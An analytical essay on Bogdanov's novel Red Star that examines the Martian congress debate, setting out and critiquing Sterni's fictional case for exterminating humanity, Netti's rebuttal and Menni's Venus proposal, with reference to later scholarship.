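# Sterni's Case for Exterminating Humanity in Bogdanov's Red Star

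## The novel and the shortage on Mars

Alexander Bogdanov's *Red Star*, first published in St. Petersburg in 1908, is a science-fiction novel about a socialist civilization on Mars. Page numbers refer to Charles Rougle's 1984 English translation. In the third part, Martian scientists and planners meet to discuss a forecast food shortage and consider moving part of the population to Earth (pp. 110–121). The mathematician Sterni argues that this would require killing all of humanity, and that the Martians would be right to do it. The physician Netti opposes him, and Menni, who chairs the meeting, turns the discussion to Venus. Bogdanov presents Martian society as more humane than any on Earth, yet in this debate it weighs the lives of people it considers less developed against the growth of its own population.

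### Bogdanov and the revolution of 1905

Bogdanov (1873–1928), whose real name was Alexander Malinovsky, was a physician, philosopher and revolutionary. He earned his medical degree in 1899. When the Russian Marxist party split in 1903, he sided with the Bolsheviks, the more radical faction, under Vladimir Lenin. In his introduction to the 1984 edition, Richard Stites describes the two men as close associates from 1904 to 1907, with Lenin mostly abroad and Bogdanov running the underground network inside Russia. In 1905, amid strikes, mutinies and peasant revolts, Tsar Nicholas II granted a constitution and a parliament. His government then crushed the radical wing of the revolution with martial law, summary trials and shootings. By the summer of 1907, Lenin thought the revolution was over. Bogdanov still hoped for another uprising, and according to Stites, he wrote *Red Star* out of that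 hope.

The disagreement over tactics and another over philosophy ended the alliance. Lenin expelled Bogdanov from the Bolshevik Center, the faction's leading body, in 1909, according to EBSCO's *Aleksandr Aleksandrovich Bogdanov*. *The Other Bolsheviks*, a history of the movement, reports that Bogdanov and his allies left Paris for the writer Maxim Gorky's home on Capri. The novel went through at least five printings in Soviet Russia. Bogdanov meant some of its inventions literally. His Martians exchange blood to prolong their lives, and in 1926 he founded an institute for blood transfusion in Russia. He died two years later, after exchanging blood with a student who had malaria and tuberculosis.

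### Leonid and the recording

The narrator, Leonid, is a 27-year-old Bolshevik who writes about the structure of matter. A comrade called Menni turns out to be a Martian in a mask and invites him to Mars aboard the etheroneph, a spaceship driven by radioactive decay. Leonid is to be a "living link between the human races of Earth and Mars" (p. 34). The Martians had searched all the major nations for a person with good health, a flexible mind, few attachments and "as little individualism as possible" (p. 43). Sterni had spent six months in France and telegraphed that there was no point in looking there.

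On the voyage, the elderly chemist Letta is preparing an experiment for Leonid when an explosion tears a hole in the hull. Letta plugs it with his body and dies. Afterwards Leonid notices that Sterni sometimes looks at him with open hostility. Leonid thinks this is because an outstanding scientist has died for his sake, and a mathematician cannot help comparing the value of the life lost with the value of the life spared (p. 50). Sterni later makes the same comparison between Earth and Mars.

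On Mars, Leonid works himself into exhaustion, begins to hallucinate, and spends several weeks ill under Netti's care. As he recovers, he learns that Netti, whom he had taken for a man, is a woman, and they become lovers. Some months later she leaves with Menni on a large mining expedition to Venus. She gives him reasons for going, but he suspects she is hiding another.

Suspicious, Leonid looks into the Colonial Group, the scientists, statisticians and industry representatives who plan interplanetary voyages. The group had held a congress while he was ill, and Netti had attended but refused to let him come. The colonial library will give him only the resolutions, and the librarian says that nobody took detailed minutes. Leonid does not believe this, so he slips into the sound archive, where he finds fifteen recordings, one for each session (pp. 106–109). From the label on the sixth he learns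 that the meeting discussed mass colonization, considered Earth and Venus, and tentatively chose Venus. He therefore knows that humanity has a reprieve before he plays the recording and learns what the threat was.

### A society without laws

The Martians have no classes, no state and no money. They number in the billions and speak one language. Their history was gentler than Earth's, and their socialist revolution came mainly through strikes. Everyone takes whatever they want from the common stock, and all work is voluntary, typically four to six Earth hours a day. The Central Institute of Statistics, the planning office, makes this possible. Its agents track stockpiles, output and the size of every workforce, and it calculates how many hours of labor each industry lacks. Boards in the factories display the figures, which change every hour, and people move to where they see a shortage (pp.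 65–68). The Institute gives no orders. It must also plan for future changes, since a new machine or an exhausted mine will shift labor across several industries at once.

Martian society makes decisions quickly. Leonid is struck by how short and businesslike the public meetings are, and by how often they end in unanimity. Once a meeting approves a project, volunteers fly in by the hundreds and thousands and finish it within days or weeks (p. 87). Bogdanov describes no court or parliament that could overrule a meeting of experts. If the Colonial Group decided on something terrible, little could stop it except the judgment of the people in the room and of the volunteers who would have to carry it out.

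The Martians also have no moral rule against using force. Leonid learns this at Netti's hospital, where he remarks that he has now come across coercion twice on Mars. Netti agrees that it exists and compares force to "a bitter medicine." She thinks Mars differs from Earth in how force is used rather than in how much of it there is. On Earth, she says, people have turned violence into laws and norms of justice, which then oppress everyone. On Mars, a violent person is either ill or has judged force to be necessary, in which case it is "the rational act of a rational being" (p. 82). No code can foresee every case in which force will be necessary, so the decision depends on the circumstances. Leonid worries that this leaves room for arbitrary treatment, and Netti replies that a reasonable person is incapable of excessive violence.

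She means to describe a humane order, and in daily life it is one. The first instance of coercion Leonid thinks of comes from the Children's Colony, where a small boy breaks the leg of a frog-like animal with a stick. Nella, Netti's mother and an educator there, raps him on the hand with the same stick so that he will know what he has done, and the boy decides that they must mend the leg. That evening, at a lecture about Venus, he cries over a giant lizard that explorers killed with a grenade (pp. 71–73). Martian children learn to feel for lower creatures, but Netti's principle gives that feeling no special protection. If someone could show that destroying another people was the rational course, a Martian would have no commandment to cite against it and could only try to show that the reasoning was bad, as Netti later has to do.

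### The three speakers

Leonid first sees Sterni as a broad-shouldered giant with a cold, almost sinister expression. Sterni has few equals as a mathematician. He found the errors in the calculations behind the early voyages to Earth, some of which were serious enough on their own to doom an expedition. Leonid later hears about his character from Nella (pp. 103–104). Netti was among the young people who attended Sterni's lectures about Earth, and he answered her endless questions so attentively and patiently that their friendship grew into marriage. In time she came to dislike his "coldly analytical intellect" and the way he took her dreams apart one after another. She found relief with Letta, who shared her belief in a future union of the two worlds. For a while she was married to both men, as Martian custom allows, and she broke with Sterni for good only after Letta's death.

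During the voyage, Netti gives a fairer account of Sterni than one might expect (pp. 44–45). She says that hostility is alien to him. His weakness, in her view, is that he understands things by dividing them, and "an analysis of the parts of something" yields less than the whole, just as a living body is more than its organs. He is therefore worse than most at understanding other people's moods and thoughts, and his conclusions can be one-sided and very severe. She adds that his reports on the French were like that, although they contained nothing incorrect. Bogdanov thus prepares the reader for a speaker who may reach the wrong conclusion even if all his facts are correct.

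Netti is the physician the Martians call on when established medicine reaches its limits. She has been passionate about Earth since childhood. She once wrote to Menni asking him to bring her an orphan from there to raise, and was indignant to learn that his first expedition had captured a man and forced him to teach them languages. To Leonid she compares the two humanities to brothers, the elder calm and the younger stormy, wasteful and possibly the greater artist (pp. 56–57). She already knows Sterni, her opponent at the congress, and by then she is also in love with Leonid, which gives her a personal reason to want humanity to survive.

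Menni leads the expeditions and runs a large underground laboratory, but he has no authority to command. His companions follow his instructions on flying the ship because he has the most experience with it, just as he follows Netti's on matters of health. They trust his judgment to an unusual degree, and he chairs the congress.

### The shortage and the refusal to limit births

The food shortage is the latest of several crises. Leonid learns of the earlier ones when he asks Enno, a young astronomer and poet he met on the voyage, what a happy and peaceful people could write tragedies about (pp. 79–80). Enno answers that the Martians are at peace with one another but not with nature. They have recently increased their exploitation of the planet tenfold, while their population is growing and its needs are growing even faster.

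Seventy years before Leonid's visit, the Martians ran out of coal while hydroelectric power was not yet ready to replace it. To gain time to redesign their machines, they felled a large part of their forests, which disfigured the planet and worsened its climate for decades. About twenty years before the visit, they found that their iron ore was nearly gone, and they diverted a huge share of their technical resources to extracting aluminum from the soil and developing hard alloys. Leonid learns of another case when he takes a job in a clothing factory. The Martians used to grow plants for fiber, but they needed more grain, so they switched first to mineral fibers and then to synthetic ones (p. 97).

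The Martians found a substitute in each of these cases, though each had drawbacks. They have no substitute for food yet. Their statisticians estimate that food will run short in thirty years unless chemists can make protein from inorganic matter. (Bogdanov does not specify whether these are Martian years, which last 686 Earth days.) Enno sees no easy help from other planets, because Venus is still inaccessible, Earth is inhabited, and the radioactive fuel for such voyages is limited.

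Leonid then asks whether a lower birth rate would solve the problem. Enno rejects the idea with some heat, saying that to check births would be "capitulating to the elements." A people that did so would be giving up the idea that life can grow without limit, and its growth would soon stop altogether. Enno describes the struggle with nature as a war that the Martians can win only while they are on the offensive. If they do not let their army grow, the elements will besiege them from every side. Their faith in their collective strength and common life would then weaken, and so would the meaning of each individual life, because the whole lives in every person, as in each cell of an organism, and every person lives through the whole. Enno concludes that limiting births is the last thing the Martians would resort to, and that if it happened in spite of them it would "herald the beginning of the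 end."

Parts of this argument are weak. A population that holds steady has not surrendered, and its members can go on working and inventing. The image of an army on the attack also fits badly with the history Enno has just told, in which rising numbers and needs keep causing new shortages. The claim about meaning is harder to dismiss. If Martians find their lives worthwhile only as parts of an expanding whole, they would lose something by deciding to stop expanding, even if nobody went hungry.

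Living Martians would bear that burden. Enno does not appeal to the interests of possible people, those who will exist only if the Martians keep having children at the present rate. Sterni brings them into the argument. Enno also places birth control last among the remedies but does not rule it out, and Netti later draws on this. Leonid learns much later that the speech also has a personal side. Enno is a woman who was once married to Menni, and she came close to suicide after learning that they could never have children and then parting from him (pp. 100–101).

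At the congress, the representative of the Central Institute of Statistics projects that, at the present rate of population growth, food will begin to run short within thirty years if the Martians keep to their own planet. He does not mention changing the birth rate as an option (p. 109). Synthetic protein would avert the crisis, but nobody can guarantee it in time. He concludes that the Colonial Group must turn from scientific voyages to mass resettlement and choose at once between the two planets within reach. Menni asks whether anyone objects to the facts or the arguments. No one does, so he opens the discussion only on which planet to settle.

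The figures may well be sound, but the first is partly a matter of choice. If the Martians had fewer children, the same forecast would put the shortage later, or possibly rule it out, and they would have more time for the chemistry. Sterni is about to ask the meeting to choose between the growth of Martian life and the survival of humanity, but they face that choice only because they have accepted the growth rate.

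## Sterni's argument for extermination

Sterni speaks first, and he begins by denying that the meeting has anything to decide (pp. 110–116). The statisticians have asked whether the Martians should settle Venus or Earth, but he holds that only Earth can take settlers. He goes on in the same way, ruling out one course after another until a single course remains. In its strongest form, his argument runs as follows:

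1. Mars will run short of food within thirty years, and nobody can promise synthetic protein by then. The Martians must therefore settle another planet or stop their population from growing.
2. Only Venus and Earth are within reach, and Venus would kill the settlers.
3. The peoples of Earth will not give up land, so the Martians would have to seize it.
4. Settlers on seized land would face a war without end. It would corrupt them, it might destroy them, and it would finally drive them to exterminate humanity.
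5. Socialism will not spread across Earth in time to make a peaceful agreement possible, and the Martians cannot speed it up.
6. The Martians can therefore colonize Earth only if they first kill everyone on it. Otherwise they must halt their own growth.
7. To halt it would be to sacrifice a higher form of life for a lower one, which is wrong.

Conclusion: the Martians should exterminate humanity and settle Earth.

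The Soviet philosopher Ilyenkov, in *The Metaphysics of Positivism*, also sets the speech out as premises and a conclusion, but in his version Martian civilization will degenerate and perish unless it exploits other planets. Sterni never claims this. He describes the alternative as an end to growth that would "impair the entire development of our life." Ilyenkov's version makes the extermination easier to excuse, because the Martians would be killing to survive rather than to grow.

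### Venus and the price of land

Sterni argues only briefly against colonizing Venus, since his listeners know the expedition reports. The sun would weaken the colonists, storms would flatten their buildings and throw their aircraft against the mountains, and volcanic activity would bring earthquakes and tidal waves. The Martians could deal with the giant animals, though many Martians would die doing so, and they know very little about the planet's numerous and varied bacteria. Sterni accepts that people may have to die for science or the common good, but he says settlers on Venus would die for "a mad dream."

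Sterni argues that Earth has eight times the riches of Mars and a civilization that would make settlement easier, and that the only serious obstacle to colonizing it is humanity. He first considers a bargain he thinks fair, in which the peoples of Earth would cede part of their territory and the Martians would help them make far better use of the rest. He expects them to refuse because their culture rests on property defended by organized violence. Even the most advanced nations use only a small fraction of their natural resources, yet they keep trying to seize more land, and they call the plunder of weaker peoples colonial policy. They would see Martian colonization as a contest of brute strength and would force the Martians to see it that way too. Sterni makes this criticism of colonialism shortly before he proposes exterminating humanity, which would be worse than anything a colonial power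 had done.

### The logic of striking first

Sterni would see little difficulty if the Martians had to show their strength only once. The crew of a single etheroneph could turn the rays from its engine on two or three armies and wipe them out within minutes. He thinks this would kill no more people than an ordinary war on Earth and would probably do Earth's culture more good than harm.

The difficulty comes afterwards, from patriotism, which Sterni describes as a mixture of distrust toward other peoples, attachment to a territory and a way of life, collective conceit and, often, a simple thirst for destruction. It is most intense after a defeat in which the victor takes land, when it affects the best of the workers as well as the ruling classes. His account fits what he could have seen during his stay in France, which had lost Alsace and part of Lorraine to Germany in 1871.

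If Martians took part of Earth, Sterni expects the whole planet to unite in this kind of hatred. Humans could not beat them in open battle, but they could kill colonists by surprise, since destroying life is easy even for a less developed civilization. The colonists could not live among such neighbors, so they would have to evict tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of people at a time. Most of those evicted would slowly starve, because people on Earth get help only if they can pay for it, and its economies cannot quickly raise or redistribute their output. The survivors would become fanatical agitators. The colony would need a constant guard along its borders, and fear of further seizures would keep humanity united and push it to improve its weapons.

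Sterni adds that humans might obtain the Martians' own weapon. Humans already know of radioactive matter, and they could learn how to speed up its decay by spying or through their own research. Once both sides had the weapon, the Martians' more advanced civilization would no longer protect them, because whichever side attacked a few minutes earlier could annihilate the other.

Sterni expects that even if a colony survived, constant danger would make it suspicious, selfish and cruel, until it became "a militaristic republic in the midst of vanquished and invariably hostile peoples." The colonists would want revenge for their dead and move from defense to a ruthless offensive. After much hesitation and useless loss, they would conclude that humanity had to be exterminated. Sterni argues that beings who can foresee this conclusion should accept it at the start: "colonization of Earth requires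 the utter annihilation of its population." A murmur of horror runs through the hall, and Netti cries out in indignation.

This part of the speech is stronger than it may look, because surprise attacks, the loss of the secret weapon or the moral decay of the colonists could each ruin the settlement. But humans would endanger Martians in this way only after Martians had taken their land, so the argument gives the Martians no reason to strike first if they stay home. The same reasoning would justify a human first strike on a Martian colony, since humans too would have only minutes to act. Sterni also treats a likely outcome as certain when he says that the colonists would "inevitably" turn to extermination. He would have the Martians kill all humans now to avoid a long war that might end some other way.

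### Why Sterni will not wait for socialism

Sterni tells the meeting that it has only two alternatives, and Netti interrupts to deny it. Sterni replies that he knows she wants the Martians to educate the peoples of Earth in socialism and then deal with them as friends. He admits that all the Martians, himself included, have lately favored this plan. The most advanced peoples of Earth are at roughly the stage Mars was at when it dug its Great Canals. They too live under capitalism and have a working class that is fighting for socialism, so one might expect a revolution soon.

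Sterni gives two reasons for doubt. Earth is split into many states with different languages and political systems, so its workers will have to make many revolutions at different times. They will also meet far more violence than Martian workers did, because standing armies play a much larger part in Earth's social conflicts. In some important countries the ruling classes may crush a rising so thoroughly that they set socialism back by decades. Sterni notes that this has already happened, and Bogdanov's first readers remembered the recent defeat of the 1905 revolution in Russia.

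The Martians had planned to help in two ways. One was to hand over their science and technology, in the hope that modern production would clash with Earth's backward institutions and make them collapse. Sterni rejects this Marxist expectation because the technology would go to the ruling classes, who own the means of production and command the loyalty of 99 percent of scientists and engineers. They would use the new methods only as far as these increased their power. They would also turn the new weapons on the workers at once, and try to provoke an open fight before the workers could develop military methods of their own. In his introduction to the novel, Stites compares this warning with *The Iron Heel* by the American socialist Jack London, a novel Stites dates to the same year as *Red Star*.

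The other way was to fight openly alongside the socialists. Sterni doubts they would accept such an alliance but assumes it for the sake of argument. He grants that the allies would win some easy early victories, but industrial workers are a minority even in the most advanced countries. Property owners, officials and scientists could rouse small tradesmen, the poorest and least educated people, and the more backward part of the working class against the socialists. The socialists would then be as besieged as the Martian colonists in Sterni's earlier forecast, and in no position to transform society. He argues that either kind of help would delay the revolution.

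In thirty years, Mars will have 15 to 20 million more people than it can feed. The surplus will then grow by 20 to 25 million a year, reaching 215 to 270 million after another ten years. Sterni insists that large-scale colonization must begin before the shortage, because afterwards the Martians will lack the strength and resources for it.

### The forecast of besieged socialism

Sterni allows that socialism may win in some countries, but these would be "islands in a hostile capitalist and even to some extent precapitalist sea." The upper classes elsewhere would keep sending armies against them, and former property owners inside them would be ready to commit treason. Some might survive, but only in a deeply distorted form, because of the "years of encirclement, unavoidable terror and militarism, and the barbarian patriotism" that would follow. In his argument, this rules out the hope that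 the Martians could make peace with a socialist Earth, even if one came early.

Readers have taken more interest in the passage as a prophecy. Anatoly Lunacharsky, Bogdanov's brother-in-law and later the Soviet commissar of education, reviewed the novel when it came out and, according to Stites, considered Sterni's speech its high point. Nine years later the Bolsheviks took power in Russia, and foreign armies soon intervened against them in a civil war. Mlejnek (2016), in *Bolševik z Rudé planety*, reads the passage as anticipating Bogdanov's view of Soviet socialism, and finds the phrase about barbarian patriotism a fairly accurate description of the later Soviet system. In another part of the speech, Sterni predicts that Earth's socialists would fight the Martians out of loyalty to their own kind. Stites sees this as a forecast of 1914, when most European socialist parties dropped their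 internationalism and supported their own countries in the First World War.

Rumyantseva and Steila (2023), in *Aleksandr Bogdanov's Concept of Revolution and the Organisation of State*, connect the passage with what Bogdanov wrote in 1917 and 1918. He believed socialism had to involve the whole planet, and just after the war he saw no prospect of revolution even in the rest of Europe. In a letter to Lunacharsky a few weeks after the Bolsheviks took power, he complained that the party had filled up with soldiers and absorbed "the logic of soldiers' barracks." He used the term "war communism" for a system that rationed a whole society as if it were an army, and he warned against mistaking it for socialism, which he understood as a new way of working together. This resembles Sterni's forecast, but Sterni expects hostile neighbors to deform socialism from outside, whereas Bogdanov in 1917 blamed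 the world war, which had militarized Russian society and the party before any socialist state existed.

In his afterword to the 1984 edition, the historian Loren Graham goes further and suggests that Sterni's words must have haunted Bogdanov in the late 1920s, as Stalin tightened his hold on the country. Graham is guessing at what Bogdanov felt. Rumyantseva and Steila quote private notes from the former Party archive that show how bitter Bogdanov had become, including one in which he contrasted his own hopes for Marxism with what others had turned it into. But these notes focus on Lenin's personal rule and the workers' readiness to follow a leader, and none mentions encirclement or the novel.

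If Sterni correctly predicted the Soviet Union, that supports his view that Earth's socialism would be harsh and slow to spread, but not his further claim that peace with such a society would be impossible. He says only that an agreement would be "more than doubtful," yet he proposes killing everyone as if he had ruled it out.

### Why nobody could be spared

Sterni's main evidence about socialists from Earth is Leonid, a man of exceptional physical and mental health whom Menni chose from among many to bring to Mars. The Martians' way of life soon left him "seriously deranged." Sterni asks what the Martians can expect of the others if one of the best could not bear it.

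Ilyenkov puts the experiment on Leonid at the center of the argument. In his account, the Martians conclude from it that the two races are biologically and mentally incompatible. In the novel, Sterni brings up Leonid late, after declaring that colonization requires extermination, and uses him to support the point about peace with a socialist Earth. Mlejnek suggests that Leonid now sees himself as a test animal, and compares his breakdown to what an educated person of the seventeenth or eighteenth century might suffer if suddenly placed in present-day Manhattan. As the comparison suggests, Leonid's case is flawed evidence, because he was alone on a foreign planet and had worked himself to exhaustion. His illness shows some of the strain of sudden immersion in Martian life, but very little about whether two societies could trade or share land while most humans stayed at home.

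Sterni then explains why the Martians could not make an exception for socialists. They are few and scattered, so a weapon that killed everyone else could not spare them. If some did survive, they would fight the Martians without mercy, because they would never forgive the killing of millions of people to whom they had many close ties. Better technology might remove the first problem, but the second is harder to solve. The strangest part of the speech is that Sterni considers these socialists the only humans who consciously strive for a truly human life, yet would have them killed because they would remain loyal to their own kind.

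### From predictions to a duty to kill

Sterni's argument up to this point is nearly all prediction, and the predictions lead only to a choice between exterminating humanity and halting Martian growth. A Martian who accepted them could still decide to stay home and have fewer children. To justify extermination, Sterni also needs the value judgments in his closing paragraph. Those judgments would not justify it without the predictions, because Martian life could grow without killing anyone if Venus were habitable or humans were willing to share their land.

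Sterni's most important value claim is that a higher form of life must not give way to a lower one. He supports it by comparing tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of Martians, who will be born only if the population keeps growing, with the conscious socialists of Earth, who number fewer than "a few million" and whom he calls "embryonic human beings." He leaves everyone else on Earth out of the count. Earth had more than one and a half billion inhabitants when Bogdanov wrote, and even at Sterni's rate of growth the Martian surplus would need most of a century to reach that number. His figures favor extermination only if one first agrees that most human lives hardly count, so the comparison depends on his ranking of the two peoples.

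Alessio (2019), in *La realizzazione dell'utopia socialista su Marte*, compares this ranking with Charles Darwin's description of man as the most dominant animal on Earth, and notes that the Martians assume evolution always moves upward, whereas Darwin thought it could also go backward. Darwin was describing which creatures had prevailed, but Sterni needs the stronger claim that the creatures able to prevail also deserve to. Mlejnek finds the same logic in the Martians of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, who attack Earth because their own planet is running out of resources, and he points out that people can dispute what counts as higher. He asks whether the supposed superiority of the Soviet form of socialism justified the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

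Sterni also answers the objection that the universe would lose something if humanity disappeared. He replies that there is "but one Life in the Universe," and that it would gain if the more harmonious Martian socialism developed on Earth in place of the "semibarbaric" local kind. This argument works only if Martian life can fully replace what it destroys, which Netti later denies.

Sterni's last claim is that the Martians would not be cruel, since they could kill humans with far less suffering than humans constantly cause one another. He does not tell the meeting how they would do this. Even if he is right, he has answered only the charge of cruelty, because a painless death would still take the rest of each person's life. Sterni has to rely on his view that Martian lives are worth more to justify that loss.

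## Netti's reply, Menni's proposal and the outcome

Netti takes the floor after a deep silence and begins with Sterni's own phrase. He says that there is only one Life in the universe, and yet he wants to destroy a whole form of it, "a type which we can never resurrect or replace" (p. 116). Her speech is less orderly than his, but its argument runs roughly like this:

1. Life on Earth developed separately from life on Mars, under different conditions, and produced a different kind of human being.
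2. Nobody could restore this kind once it was gone, and Martian settlers would not truly take its place.
3. The cruelty and division of human history come from the abundance of life on Earth. They will pass, and they have already helped humans do some things better than the Martians did at the same stage.
4. The Martians should therefore judge humanity by the forces that will resolve its conflicts, and not by the number of socialists it has now.
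5. The two humanities could one day unite, and this would repay Mars for whatever it gave up.
6. The Martians can meet the shortage in other ways. If these fail, they can have fewer children for a time, since it is right to give up lives that have not begun for the sake of lives that have.

Conclusion: the Martians should let humanity live and prepare for an alliance with it.

Netti does not dispute most of Sterni's forecast, including his claims that humans would fight for their land and that a colony among them would turn into an armed camp. She even agrees that the Martians can do little to hasten socialism on Earth, so she gives up the plan of rapid re-education that he expected her to defend. This does not weaken her case, because she does not want the Martians to settle on Earth.

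### A richer and more violent planet

Sterni treats the brutality of human history as a mark of a lower form of life, while Netti gives it a physical cause. Earth receives eight times as much energy from the sun as Mars does, so life on Earth is more abundant and takes more forms, and more of those forms perish in competition. (Her figure is about right for the total energy each planet receives, since Earth is both larger and closer to the sun.) Millions of species crowded one another out, and more harmonious ones arose from the struggle. She thinks the same is true of human societies.

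Sterni could use this theory to support his own case by saying that if the death of countless species helped better ones to arise, the death of humanity would too. Netti comes nearest to answering this when she remarks that the Martians would only "fill in mechanically the vacuum" they had made (p. 117). The better species on Earth grew out of the struggle there, whereas settlers from Mars would arrive already developed.

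By comparison, Martian history seems to Netti so regular that it is almost schematic. Mars was already a single political whole, its small property owners gradually came over to the workers' view, and the opposing classes managed to understand each other. On Earth, a feudal order can survive inside an advanced capitalist country, and the upper classes can use a backward peasantry to crush the workers, a situation Russian readers in 1908 would have recognized from their own country. Yet Netti thinks that early capitalism developed faster on Earth than on Mars, and that the harshness of the struggle gave people an energy and a spirit of self-sacrifice that her ancestors lacked. In this respect she ranks human life above Martian life (p. 118).

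Netti finds a similar gain in humanity's divisions. They will delay its unification, but they have also produced many different views of the world, and the variety of languages has freed ideas from "the tyranny of the words" that express them. As a result, she argues, human philosophy is subtler than anything capitalist Mars produced. She regards philosophy as speculation that fills the gaps in science and expects science to replace it on Earth as it did on Mars, but she values it as a sign of talent. Human thinkers have roughly anticipated a number of Martian discoveries, and since humans outdid her ancestors in philosophy, they may one day outdo the Martians in science.

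Netti also objects that Sterni measures humanity by its number of "righteous men," which recalls Abraham's plea in Genesis that God spare Sodom if ten righteous people live there. Socialists are few because Earth has not yet resolved its conflicts, and their current number is little help in predicting how those conflicts will end. But Netti herself relies on a prediction instead of the count. Humanity might never unite, or might destroy itself first, and if the Martians spared it only for its promise, bad news from Earth would give them a reason to reconsider.

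### What Netti concedes

Netti concedes a great deal to Sterni. If humans were identical to Martians in everything but their level of development, she says, "one might be able to agree" with him, because a lower stage is worth sacrificing for a higher one and the weak must yield to the strong (p. 117). She exempts humans from this principle only because they are different from Martians as well as less advanced. She adds that Sterni himself proved the difference by describing it at length.

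Netti may be granting the principle only for the sake of argument, to show that Sterni's conclusion fails even on his own terms. But she never takes it back, and it has ugly consequences. The Martians' ancestors under capitalism differed from the Martians of her day mainly in their stage of development. If explorers found a people like those ancestors on another planet, Netti's principle would let the Martians kill them and settle there, although they would lose as much by dying as humans would.

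Bogdanov later portrayed humans as something close to Martians at an earlier stage. In his 1924 poem *A Martian Stranded on Earth*, the voice of Science tells the Martian that his race "scaled the same stairs" as humans and that its path was just as brutal (p. 238), which contradicts Netti's account of a gentle Martian history. Science calls humans the Martian's "younger blood brothers," and he resolves to work for their future. Netti also calls humans brothers, but in her speech she argues for sparing them because they differ from Martians.

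Her appeal to what can never be replaced is also a stronger defense of humanity than of individual humans. Graham compares her speech with ecologists' arguments for preserving whales and dolphins, and a species can survive the death of most of its members. Suppose Sterni proposed keeping a few million people on one continent, with their languages and libraries, and killing the rest. The human type would survive, so Netti could not object that it was gone forever. She would have to argue that too much variety would still be lost, or rely on what she says at the end of her speech about lives that already exist.

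### The midwife and the unborn child

Netti addresses the shortage at the end of her reply. She says the Martians should work harder on synthetic protein and colonize Venus as far as they are able. If they have not solved the problem in the time left, they "must temporarily check the birth rate" (p. 119). Like Enno, she treats this as a last resort, but she would turn to it before killing anyone. She asks what intelligent midwife would not sacrifice an unborn child to save the mother. The Martians, she argues, should likewise sacrifice a part of their own life that does not yet exist for the sake of others who already exist.

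Netti's comparison with a midwife answers Sterni's appeal to possible people. She reverses his image of "embryonic human beings" by making future Martians the unborn child and humanity the mother. Her case is stronger than the midwife's because Martians who put off having a child kill nobody, whereas the midwife ends a life that has already begun. Humanity is also in danger only from what the Martians may decide to do, unlike the mother, who is in danger from the birth itself.

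In other respects, the comparison makes her proposal look better than it is. The midwife gives up a child for the sake of its mother, but the Martians would give up their own children for strangers on another planet. Netti seems to feel this, since she promises that union with Earth will repay them "endlessly." The word "temporarily" also makes the sacrifice look small. By Sterni's figures, if food production stayed level, the Martians would have to forgo at least 20 million births a year until they found a remedy. Netti does not say what they should do if they never found one.

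The rule that the living come before the unborn is still the best protection Netti's speech offers humans. It covers each person, however ordinary, and does not depend on what humanity may achieve. It also conflicts with her concession, because the less developed people she might agree to sacrifice would be alive too. If she had begun with this rule, she would not have needed to show that humans were special.

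### Menni changes the subject to ore

Menni has been watching the audience and sees that most of it sides with Netti. He says his own view is very near hers, then raises what he calls a practical consideration (pp. 119–121). Mass colonization would take tens of thousands of etheronephs and a hundred times as much radioactive fuel as the Martians now use, and their known reserves are running down. They also need radioactive matter to make minus-matter, without which their ships and aircraft are too heavy to fly.

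Synthetic protein depends on the same supply of radioactive material. A few years earlier, chemists had made protein step by step, but the work took enormous time and energy and yielded very little. Menni thinks mass production will require a much faster process, in which unstable elements act on ordinary matter. Developing it would take tens of thousands of scientists and millions of experiments, and both the research and the production would consume far more radioactive material than Mars has.

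Every solution therefore depends on finding new deposits. Earth probably has rich ones, but most presumably lie as deep as those on Mars, and the Martians might dig for decades without success. On Venus, explorers have already found ore close to the surface with a photographic detector. Menni proposes a small, temporary mining colony there, on the Island of Hot Storms. It would stay for years, and perhaps only a fraction of its members would return. Sterni had called the settlement of Venus a mad dream, but Menni's miners would need to control only a small area. Later speakers discuss technical details. Some doubt the expedition will succeed, but all agree that the Martians must attempt it, and the meeting adopts Menni's resolution.

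In the novel, the meeting never votes on extermination. Its resolution concerns only Venus, so anyone who agreed with Sterni could support it without giving up any of his premises. The murmur of horror at Sterni's speech and Menni's remark about the majority do show that most of the audience opposed him. But *Coexistence in Alexander Bogdanov's Utopia* (Aleksandra Djurasovic and Milan Djurasovic, 2021) is mistaken in stating that the other scientists outvoted him and chose a more ethical and sustainable course.

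The resolution is also tentative, and Menni expressly leaves mass colonization for a later decision. His plan gives humanity more time, but it is risky because the ore that the chemists need for protein could also fuel the ships for an invasion of Earth. If the miners succeeded, they would remove a large practical obstacle to Sterni's proposal, and only the Martians' moral judgment would then stop them from carrying it out.

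### Sterni's doubts and his death

Before she left, Netti told Leonid that ten etheronephs would carry 1,500 to 2,000 people to Venus, most of them construction workers who would build walls against the scorching wind. She said that regular contact with Earth depended on the ore (pp. 94–95), but did not tell him that Earth's survival might depend on it too. The recording explains why she went, but Leonid can barely recall her speech or Menni's. He keeps remembering fragments of Sterni's, and becomes convinced that everyone on Earth will die because he fell ill. Eventually he flies to Sterni's observatory, without knowing what he wants there.

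Sterni receives Leonid calmly and says that the plan is now "quite out of the question," since the meeting adopted a different resolution. He will not disown it entirely, but he would no longer defend it as confidently. Leonid's recovery and his work in Martian society, he says, "have partly demolished my arguments" (p. 124). He has not retreated far, because Leonid's recovery counts against his claim that even the best humans cannot adapt to Martian life but has no bearing on whether a higher form of life may destroy a lower one. Sterni does not mention Netti's arguments.

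Leonid can only repeat scraps of what he hears. When he says "Annihilation ... partly," Sterni turns pale and looks at him anxiously. A moment later Leonid seizes a heavy instrument and kills him with a blow to the temple. Leonid's recovery had weakened the case against humanity, but the killing gives the Martians new evidence for it. Leonid thinks Sterni's idea will revive and Earth is doomed through his fault. He is repeating Sterni's mistake of judging a whole people by one sick man. The Martians treat him as a patient, placing him in a mental hospital and then sending him home. He suspects this is a disguised death sentence and asks only that they throw his body into space.

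### Leonid on Earth and Netti's return

Leonid recovers at a provincial hospital under his old comrade Werner, who takes the murder for a delusion. As his mind clears, he begins to see the revolutionaries he knows, including their leaders, as children who only dimly understand their own lives. He feels sympathy and "fraternal solicitude for these embryonic human beings" (p. 131). The phrase is Sterni's, but Leonid applies it to everyone he has known on Earth and insists that he feels no contempt. Netti had written to him in a similar spirit that she loved him also as a mother who guides her child into a new life (p. 106). Both accept much of Sterni's ranking but draw the opposite conclusion from it, just as most people think a child's immaturity calls for more care.

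Leonid then writes his story and tries to explain why he failed (pp. 133–136). He blames his habits as an intellectual who had worked mostly alone or as a teacher and leader of others. He thinks a factory worker used to comradeship might have found Mars easier, and that Menni should look for one. If he is right, Sterni based his view of humanity on a badly chosen example. Leonid takes Netti's love for him as proof that the two worlds are close enough to unite one day.

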